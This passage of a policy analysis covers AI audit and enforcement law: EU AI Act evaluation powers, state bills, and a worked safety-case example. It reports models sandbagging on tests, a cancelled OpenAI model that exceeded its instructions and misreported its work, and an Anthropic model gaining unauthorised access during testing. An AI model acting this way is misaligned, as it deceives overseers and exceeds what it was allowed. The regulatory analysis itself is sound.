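For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only software that plays a large enough part in hiring decisions, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does.

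In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Illinois avoids part of this problem. A developer can't escape its law by saying that the model plays only a small part in a decision, and the state will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Officials can check this short list against the audit reports on the companies' websites, but they will still need technical staff to notice when a report is weak.

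The EU's Digital Services Act has been more effective at producing audits. It makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. The rules require reasonable assurance, and a negative finding on any one duty makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, or have audited it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations in a separate report. If it has not carried out a recommendation, it must explain why.

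The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms, and several of the opinions were negative. Auditors paid by the companies they audit are therefore sometimes willing to criticise them, at least under detailed rules on independence and reporting. The audits were weaker where the law uses terms such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", because auditors had to rely partly on the platforms' own benchmarks.

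The audits did not replace the regulator either. The European Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened a year before the first audits appeared. Illinois requires audits but gives its officials much less power to investigate than the Commission has, so more will depend on the quality of the auditor's report.

### Licensing auditors

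A state can let developers choose their auditors and still control who may do the work. California's AB 1405, which the state Assembly passed in June 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct. As first introduced, SB 813 would instead have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Both bills belonged to the two-year session that ended on November 30, 2026, so any proposal that had not passed by then needs a new bill. Virginia has chosen to study the question first.

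Enrolment alone would identify auditors but not show whether their work is good. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with different grades and specialties, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw it. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The new body would also give small audit firms some protection, since a developer could no longer dismiss every critical finding as one firm's unusual opinion.

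At the federal level, companies have so far made voluntary promises. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Because either is enough, a company can keep the pledge by commissioning model tests, without ever having anyone audit its conduct.

Congress also has a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic circulated its own draft of a federal law, which leaked in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes that draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He objects that it would have overridden a great deal of state law. Dario Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

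Congress could override the Illinois audit requirement, with or without creating a federal one. If it doesn't, Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets developers comply through federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. Those rules must require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and cover both incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risk.

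## Turning results into evidence of compliance

A regulator can't tell whether a developer obeyed the law just from the fact that its model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer has to supply an argument that connects this result to the legal requirement. If one premise is false, the argument doesn't support its conclusion, however careful the test was.

### From a score to a legal claim

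Before the outside laboratory's test, the company with the threshold of 25 could have argued that its framework didn't require stronger safeguards, so it could release the model without them. The argument has seven premises and a conclusion.

| Step | What the company argues | Practice that supports it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | State law requires the company to follow the framework in force at release | Legal analysis, with an audit to confirm the version | The company relies on an old version or the wrong document |
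| Threshold | The framework requires stronger safeguards once any test shows that the model can solve 25 tasks | Evaluation, for the human baseline behind the number; audit, for the wording | The baseline was too high, or the wording lets the company choose which test counts |
| Score | The model solved 12 tasks | Evaluation | Software faults, leaked answers, or a test of a different version |
| Uncertainty | The true rate is probably between 7% and 20% | Evaluation | Related tasks make the real range wider |
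| Elicitation | No setup open to a misuser would raise the score to 25 | Capability elicitation, by outsiders as well as staff | Someone builds a better scaffold |
| Link to real harm | A model that can't solve 25 tasks can't do the gang's work | Threat modelling and more realistic evaluations | The gang finds a route that the tasks don't cover |
| Safeguards | The usual safeguards are enough for a model below the threshold | Evaluation of the safeguards under attack; audit of whether they were switched on | Attackers get around them, or some customers never have them |
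| Conclusion | The company complied when it released the model without stronger safeguards | Audit | A premise is false, or the company claims more than the premises support, such as "the model is safe" |

In this case the elicitation premise failed. The company's own best score was 16, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 24%, so the model would have passed even if the rule had required the upper end of the interval to stay below the threshold. But the interval does not account for the effect of a better scaffold, which the laboratory used to reach 27.

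A score above the threshold needs less supporting evidence than a score below it. To show that the framework required stronger safeguards, a regulator has to point to the duty, the wording of the threshold and a valid score, but doesn't have to show that anyone's elicitation was good enough. The confidence interval for a score of 27% is about 19% to 36%, so the true rate could still be under 25%. This doesn't help the company, because its framework refers to the result of any test. If the framework had referred to the model's true success rate, the company could have disputed the finding.

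Small doubts about separate premises can add up. If a regulator is 95% confident in each of the seven premises, the chance that all of them are true is at most 95%, and it could be as low as 65% if no two of them can be false at once.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that after further evaluations the company believed GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework. OpenAI had previously said that the model might reach that level. A model at the Critical level that has "the right tools and access" can discover new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. Because this definition makes elicitation part of the threshold, a low score from a model with poor tools would not show that it was below the Critical level.

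### Declaring the assumptions

Several premises in the table are assumptions that developers seldom state. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that the law should make developers list these assumptions and defend them. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. For a model that already exists, they identify three main assumptions:

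- Evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the dangerous task, so success at the first is necessary for success at the second.
- Evaluators have adequately brought out the model's capabilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. To do so, testers have to understand the threats as well as attackers do, but they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own. Such a model might notice a route to harm that no human thought of, or succeed by a method that doesn't need the skills tested. It might also underperform on the tests on purpose.

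Barnett and Thiergart list seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs will appear before the dangerous ability does, and that the gap in training computation will be large enough for testers to catch them. Suppose the company treats a score of 15 as an early warning and tests its model each time the training computation doubles. If the score goes from 10 to 30 within one doubling, the same test will reveal both the early warning and the danger. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet predict how large this gap will be, or whether there will be one. They are more hopeful about tracking the causes of progress, such as computation, data and algorithms, if developers have to report them honestly.

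Under the proposal, developers would publish their list of assumptions and the reasons for them, unless publishing them would be dangerous, and outside experts would review both. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, or if the developer couldn't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions held "with very high probability".

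One objection to the stopping rule is that it would halt work on the most advanced models whatever their test scores, if nobody can currently justify the assumptions about autonomous models. Barnett and Thiergart may be right that a halt is justified, but a legislature that wants one should debate it directly instead of adopting it through a rule on test documentation.

The second assumption also sets a very demanding standard. Tasks can be useful evidence even if a model occasionally fails them but could still do harm, provided the developer has other protections. All three assumptions support an argument that the model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about Astra's hacking skills, so its case had to rest on safeguards, which depend on their own assumptions.

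A disclosure rule could also produce pages of standard legal wording, and it would miss any assumption that nobody has noticed. But stating an assumption specifically makes it easier to test. If the company had written "we assume that no gang can build a better scaffold than ours", the laboratory's result would have refuted it within weeks. Disclosure with outside review would be useful even if a legislature rejected the stopping rule.

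The Code of Practice already requires part of this. Under the European Commission's chapter, a developer must tell the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. The chapter doesn't require the developer to publish these explanations in full, and one poorly justified assumption doesn't automatically stop a release.

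### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. Britain began to require them for offshore platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

The writer starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A developer may argue that its model lacks the ability to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not try. The company's original argument was about ability. After the score of 27 it needs a new safety case, based on safeguards:

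- **Main claim:** releasing the model will cause no more than one additional ransomware attack on a hospital group in 20 years.
- **Filters:** the new filters stop most gangs that ask for help. The evidence is the laboratory's attempts to get past them.
- **Monitoring:** staff detect and block most gangs that do get past. The evidence is a set of practice attacks.
- **Security:** nobody can steal the weights and run the model without filters. The evidence is an outside security review.

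Suppose the company expects 40 gangs a year to try. In the laboratory's tests, 3 of 30 expert teams got past the filters. The company estimates that its monitoring would miss 20% of the gangs that did so, and that 5% of the gangs it missed would carry out an attack they couldn't have managed otherwise. If the weights stay secure, the expected number of additional attacks is:

40 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.04 a year

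This is one attack in 25 years, which is within the limit. But 3 successes in 30 attempts are consistent with a true bypass rate of 26%, which would mean 0.10 attacks a year, or twice the limit. The company therefore improves its monitoring until practice attacks show that it misses only 8% of intruders. Even with a bypass rate of 26%, the company would then expect about 0.04 attacks a year.

Writing the argument this way shows which numbers come from tests. The laboratory measured the bypass rate, and practice attacks tested the monitoring, but the 40 gangs and the 5% are estimates. If 80 gangs tried, the company would exceed its limit at the 26% bypass rate, so a regulator should ask what the estimate of 40 is based on.

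A well-argued safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed only the year before. An official review found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A developer that has already announced a release date may make the same mistake. It can reduce the risk by paying someone to look for flaws in the safety case and giving the findings to whoever decides on the release.

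### Which duties the company breached

Suppose the company has signed the Code of Practice and released its model on March 20, 2028, when all three state laws will apply in full. As in the audit example, one data centre handling 4% of requests lacked the new filters for nine days.

**The duty to test.** The company ran its own tests, removed the model's refusals, hired a laboratory and accepted the higher score. Together, these steps make a good case that it evaluated the model's hacking ability properly, although its first test alone would not have. Its tests of the new filters are more doubtful. Only ten business days passed between the laboratory's report and the release, while the Commission's chapter describes at least 20 as appropriate for most evaluations. The company would have to explain why ten were enough.

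The company breached its duty to follow its framework, because the framework required the stronger safeguards before release and some customers didn't have them for nine days. The small share of requests involved affects only the size of the penalty, which depends on severity. An auditor's finding that the company "substantially complied" would not be a defence either, because the Illinois penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company the clause covers.

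EU law requires the company to keep risk acceptable. If every gang had found the unprotected data centre, the expected rate would have been 0.16 attacks a year (40 × 1 × 0.08 × 0.05), about three times the company's limit. Over nine days, the gap would have added about a 0.3% chance of an attack. The company can argue that such a brief lapse doesn't mean it failed to mitigate the risk. The AI Office can reply that the company had judged the risk acceptable only with the filters in place, and had never approved a release without them. The outcome is uncertain, but the company would have a much stronger case if it could show from its logs that nobody used the gap.

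What the company may truthfully report is easier to settle:

- "The model solved 12 of 100 tasks" is true of the first test but misleading on its own.
- "In our own tests, the model never solved more than 16 tasks" is also true, and a reader would still wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.
- "The required safeguards were in place at release" is false.
- "The model solved 12 tasks in our first test, 16 without refusals and 27 with an outside laboratory's scaffold. This exceeded our threshold. We added the required safeguards, but 4% of requests lacked them until March 29" is accurate and lets a reader judge the company's conduct.

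### The EU model report

Signatories to the Code must give the AI Office a model report by the time they place a model on the market. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

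The report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, so the company would have to disclose all three scores. It must also describe how staff ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. It must include any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If there was no external evaluator, the developer must justify the exception it used.

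For each relevant evaluation, the developer must attach at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. Random selection stops the developer from choosing only flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. In the company's first test, the model cheated in 2 of 100 runs. Five random transcripts would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of those two, and the AI Office would need 78 transcripts for a 95% chance. The AI Office has the right to ask for a larger sample, and should do so when a decision depends on a rare behaviour.

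A model report can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. If researchers publish a much better way to test hacking ability, the developer may have to repeat its assessment and update the report. Serious incidents, new tools and new uses can also make this necessary. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

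### US transparency reports

The public US reports contain only summaries, which a developer may include in a system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 shows much of the reasoning from results to claims. For biology, it shows which evaluations OpenAI used to assess each of the "High" and "Critical" thresholds and which were only informational. It also has separate sections on safeguards and threat modelling.

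When a developer has two frameworks, it can be unclear which one the law requires it to follow. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, and a separate Preparedness Framework, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the document is not its statutory framework. A state could answer that the statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices. Developers with two frameworks should state in both which promises they make under which law.

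### Records and how long to keep them

| Record | Who can see it | How long the developer must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations, safety mitigations and integration into other systems (Code) | The AI Office, on request | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| Records of serious incidents (Code) | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | At least 5 years from the incident or the record, whichever is later |
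| Original text behind redactions in published documents (Illinois) | The developer, and an auditor where relevant | 5 years |
| Full audit report (Illinois) | The developer and the auditor; the state and the public get a redacted version | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years |

Signatories must also be able to show the AI Office their key decisions and their reasons for considering a method state of the art. The chapter sets no separate retention period for these records, but the company should keep them for ten years as well, because a test log from 2028 will be hard to interpret in 2036 if nobody can explain why the threshold was 25.

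### The exemption for "similarly safe" models

The Code reduces the work for a model that is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. The developer doesn't have to use external evaluators for the risk in question or publish a summary of its model report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer doesn't have to provide the six-monthly updates either.

The developer first needs a safe reference model. This can be a model that has been through the full process with an acceptable result, or one that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model's design and behaviour well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three tests:

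1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from negligible differences.
3. There are no known differences, such as new abilities or weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

If the company makes a smaller model that solves 22 tasks with the laboratory's scaffold, compared with 27 for the original, the smaller model may qualify. But if the company also lets it control a web browser, which the original couldn't do, the lower score isn't enough, because the browser may allow new forms of attack.

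A series of exempted models could slowly become more dangerous. The chapter lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. A similarly safe model can also become a reference model once it has completed the process. If each of five successive models solved two more tasks than the one before, the last would solve eight more than the first. The AI Office can guard against this by asking for a comparison with the last model that external evaluators tested.

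The exemption for older models is also generous, since nobody may ever have assessed them to the Code's standard. If a reference model loses its status, for example because a later test reveals a danger, the developer has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped. A dangerous model could remain on sale during that time, although the developer would still have to act if it no longer judged the risk acceptable.

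### Why following the Code is weaker than following a harmonised standard

Following the Code is a recognised way for a developer to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still decide that the developer's evidence is insufficient. A harmonised standard would give the developer more protection. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, a developer that meets the standard is legally presumed to comply (the "presumption of conformity").

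The difference affects who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a harmonised standard required ten attempts at each hacking task, and the company made ten. The Commission would presume that ten attempts were enough and would need grounds to challenge that. Under the Code, the company has to show that making ten attempts is state of the art and matches what the gang in its threat model could do.

The presumption would cover only the duties in the standard, so a standard on evaluation would not help a company that reported an incident late. If the standard set a fixed number of attempts, that number could become outdated as methods improve, whereas the Code's references to the "state of the art" become more demanding without an amendment. An international standard doesn't create the presumption by itself, even if a developer uses it to meet part of the Code.

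### Misleading statements and the good-faith exception

The company's statement that its safeguards were in place at release was false, so it may also have broken the ban on misleading statements. Section 10(f) in the Illinois General Assembly's May 2026 amendment prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

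The exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The company has to satisfy both conditions, so the result depends on what happened before March 20:

- If the deployment software wrongly reported that every data centre had the filters, and staff had tested that software, the company was probably both honest and reasonable.
- If nobody checked, the people who wrote the statement may have believed it, but a court could find that belief unreasonable.
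- If an engineer had warned the release manager about the missing filters, the company would find it hard to show good faith.

The exception also becomes harder to use once the company learns about the gap. The company can't reasonably repeat the statement after that, and it should correct the version on its website. A developer that records the evidence behind each public claim can more easily defend an honest mistake and notice when a claim needs correcting.

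The Illinois text allows only the state attorney general to sue for penalties and gives private individuals no right to sue for violations of the Act. It leaves other laws in force, so an investor who lost money after relying on a company's safety claims might still sue under securities law, and could use the same facts.

### How an audit can be used against the company that paid for it

An auditor who finds the nine-day gap has to list it if it is material, and the company has to publish the report with any permitted redactions. The attorney general then has the date, the affected service and the auditor's explanation. Cooley warns that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and their findings could serve as evidence in investigations, enforcement and private lawsuits. After reading the report, the company also can't claim it didn't know about the gap.

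The law firm advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which generally keeps confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice out of court. A company might ask its lawyers to organise a practice audit and try to keep the resulting advice privileged. The test logs would not become privileged just because a lawyer read them, and the company can hardly claim confidentiality for an official report it has published.

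The Illinois text exempts an auditor's notes and working papers from public-records requests if they reach the state. This keeps them from journalists and competitors, but it doesn't stop the attorney general from using them, and a court might order the company or auditor to produce copies in a lawsuit.

These risks give companies a reason to prefer a narrow audit and cautious wording, but also to fix problems early. A report showing that the company found the gap on March 29, closed it the same day and corrected its public statement may help the company argue for a lower penalty. The same finding would do far more damage if the company had left the false statement online until the auditor discovered it.

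### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Test results can also lead a company to cancel a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). She also criticised how the model reported its work to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI saw what it considered high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

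These results concerned the model's tendencies. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, even though it had reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability, because the company judged that stronger safeguards made the release acceptable. But a filter that blocks hacking requests does little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions during ordinary work and then inaccurately reporting what it did. OpenAI instead cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

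The state laws would have barred the release only if OpenAI's own framework did. Under the Code, a signatory may go ahead only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. But in its public explanation, OpenAI referred to "the bar" without saying whether it came from the Code, one of its frameworks or a separate internal standard.

The decision is good evidence that test results can stop a planned launch, since OpenAI gave up a product it had wanted to sell. But it is weak evidence of how the company set its standard, because Jain's statement included no scores or threshold, and the state laws require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Unless OpenAI publishes the cancelled model's results, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, performed better or was held to a lower standard.

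## How regulators test models and weigh the evidence

A regulator that doubts a developer's account can ask for more documents or test the model itself. Of the authorities that enforce the four laws, only the European Commission has express power to order a developer to open its model for testing. US state officials work mainly from documents, and the UK and US testing institutes depend on developers' cooperation.

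### From a request for information to a test

The company that released its model on March 20, 2028 sent the AI Office a model report with three scores (12, 16 and 27 out of 100) and a safety case based on filters and monitoring. Suppose an official notices that the laboratory gave the model only one attempt at each task in the test where it scored 27. A gang would try more than once, so the official suspects that the model is more dangerous than reported.

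Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the documents the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A developer can send transcripts of its tests, but they can't show what the model would have done with ten attempts if it was given fewer.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for testing a model. The AI Office may check whether the developer is complying, if the developer's answers to requests under Article 91 were insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, especially after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

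Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. An official who expects to ask for new safeguards therefore has a reason to evaluate the model, even if the documents already raise concerns.

### What an access order can require

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It was adopted on July 20, less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began. An access order must specify the technical means, the parts of the model, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity, which can decide whether a test is practical. For example, if the AI Office wants 2,000 runs of three hours each, the test will take 125 days if the company allows two runs at a time,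 but five days if it allows 50.

The order may cover an API, source code, the model's weights, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights to check a release date.

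In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) explained why the Future of Life Institute supported this list when the Commission consulted on it. The AI Act itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so a developer could have spent months in court arguing about what that covered. Uuk also cited METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model, for which METR had warned that it could not rule out sandbagging with its setup and had too little information about the model to interpret some results.

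The Regulation refers to access to the weights, and testers could work on the developer's own machines. That would avoid making extra copies of the weights, which developers can fairly object to because each one could be stolen.

Uuk wanted the text to guarantee access to the model both with and without its safeguards. The final list doesn't mention a version without safeguards, known as a "helpful-only" version. Testers who can train the model could remove its refusals themselves, but that takes time, so the AI Office should specify in the order which version it wants.

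### Switching off the developer's logs

The Commission may require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Uuk supported this power because a developer that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. For example, it could read the AI Office's prompts and add them to its filters, which would then pass the test without being any better at stopping a gang from misusing the model.

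This power creates a security risk, because companies use logs to detect theft and the AI Office would be switching some of them off just as new people gained access to the model. The AI Office can reduce this risk by ordering the company not to record prompts and answers while letting it record any attempt to copy the weights.

It also leaves the company without its own record of the test. If the AI Office reports a score of 41, the company can't check its servers to see whether a software fault produced some of the flags. The AI Office should therefore keep every transcript and a hash of the weights it tested, because it may have to defend the score in court.

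### Choosing the testers

The AI Office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a public contract, or directly from the scientific panel.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, previous appointments, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. An automatic ban would exclude every laboratory that had tested a model under contract in the past year, which probably includes most of those with relevant experience.

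Uuk criticised the draft for being weaker than the rules for other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency, for instance, bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. But Uuk also proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others are qualified, and applying stricter rules after that.

The final text requires experts to declare their interests and lets the Commission dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt. Uuk had asked for both. The text omits the 12-month ban Uuk wanted on joining a developer after an evaluation, so an expert could still hope for a job at the company under test. The company can also object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

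### When the regulator's result differs from the developer's

The AI Office's testers use their own scaffold and make ten attempts at each of the company's 100 tasks. The model solves 41, compared with 27 in the laboratory's test.

The AI Office first has to rule out chance. Because both teams used the same tasks, it can look at the ones that only one team solved. Suppose both teams solved 24 tasks, only the laboratory solved another 3, and only the AI Office solved another 17. If the two setups were equally good, either team would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 20 tasks. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would then happen about once in 400 comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation.

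The testers then need to know what made the difference, so they run the two missing combinations:

| | Laboratory's scaffold | AI Office's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 27 | 29 |
| Ten attempts per task | 38 | 41 |

Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts. The gang in the company's threat model could afford more than 16,000 attempts, so it could easily make ten.

The AI Office shouldn't average the two results, because the average, 34, would describe neither setup. Both scores can be correct, and the higher one is the better guide to what someone misusing the model could do. If the AI Office had instead obtained the lower score, with the model solving only 9 tasks, it would have learned that its own elicitation was poor, and it should not use that result to reassure anyone.

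A high score can still be wrong or irrelevant. The company could reasonably argue that:

- the testers used a different version from the one it sells
- some of the flags came from faults in the software or from leaked answers
- the scaffold supplied the skill, and no gang could get or build it
- the method didn't exist when the company made its assessment.

The last argument could help the company only on past compliance. If the extra tasks had depended on a scaffold published in June, the company could say that its March assessment was state of the art at the time, but it would still have to deal with the danger from June onwards. Here the argument fails for both periods, because repeated attempts were a standard method long before 2028.

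Even a valid score of 41 doesn't prove a breach of the duty to mitigate risk. The company's safety case already relied on safeguards, and assumed that 5% of the gangs that got past them would carry out an additional attack. If the abler model raises this to 10%, the expected number of additional attacks, with the cautious 26% bypass rate, becomes:

40 × 0.26 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.083 a year

This is above the company's limit of 0.05, but both percentages are estimates, so the two sides are likely to argue mainly about them. The higher score is stronger evidence that the company tested its model badly than that the remaining risk is unacceptable.

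### Preliminary findings and the developer's reply

If the Commission wants to impose a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence.

If the company gets only the minimum three weeks to answer a technical finding, it can't repeat the test in that time and still meet the Code's guideline of 20 business days. It can give reasons and ask for an extension, and the Commission should normally grant one when the dispute is about a test result and the delay wouldn't leave the public at risk.

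Once the findings arrive, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. The company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, under confidentiality terms. They can't be employees of the company, and for three years after the investigation ends they must report any job they take with the company or a competitor.

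The company's own engineers, who know the model best, may therefore not see some of the evidence. For example, a rival might have given the Commission a document stating how many attempts its own tests use. The company's outside experts could read that document but couldn't discuss it with the people who ran the company's tests.

The right of access also excludes the Commission's internal documents, but the Regulation doesn't specify whether these include raw transcripts from the AI Office's own tests. The Commission would be wise to list the transcripts in its findings and give them to the company, which has no logs of its own and can hardly contest a score without seeing the runs that produced it.

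Uuk asked the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations and to let civil society groups submit evidence. The final Regulation requires neither, so the public might not learn whether a developer passed or failed an evaluation.

### Measures, fines and urgent orders

A case can end without a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the company to strengthen its safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the company offers suitable commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. For example, the company might commit to halving the share of intruders that its monitoring misses, which would bring the expected rate back down to about 0.04 attacks a year.

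For intentional or negligent breaches, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some news reports give a maximum of 7%, but that figure applies to the AI practices that the Act bans.

Developers can also be fined for obstruction. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". A developer that refuses to let the AI Office test a model can therefore be fined even if the model would have passed.

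The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, not counting time in court. The unprotected data centre got its filters on March 29, 2028, so the company could face a fine for that gap as late as 2038.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if the evidence points at first sight to a breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. If the AI Office had learned of the unprotected data centre on March 21, it could have sought an order to stop serving the model from there.

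Uuk supported this power but wanted it to last throughout an investigation, and wanted the text to state that it covers models already on sale. The Commission made neither change. A company could argue that an order "preventing" a model from reaching the market comes too late once customers have it. The Commission can answer that the Regulation gives such an order only as an example of what the Commission may do.

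### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's inquiry into the two companies is still at the first step. In late August 2026, the Commission sent requests about safety and security to more than 30 AI companies, according to *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests as the first use of the new powers.

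The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the break-in at Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

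According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked for more information in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

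### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model from the Act until the developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. The incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Commission can't punish them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

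An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but it is weaker support for reading the existing rule that way. The exclusion depends on whether the developer has released the model or put it into service, and doesn't mention the effects of a test. Another part of the clause gives the Commission some support, because it doesn't protect testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a test meant to be contained. OpenAI could answer that it never chose to test its agents on Hugging Face.

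Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, examines a different route, based on companies' use of unreleased models for their own work. The argument has three steps:

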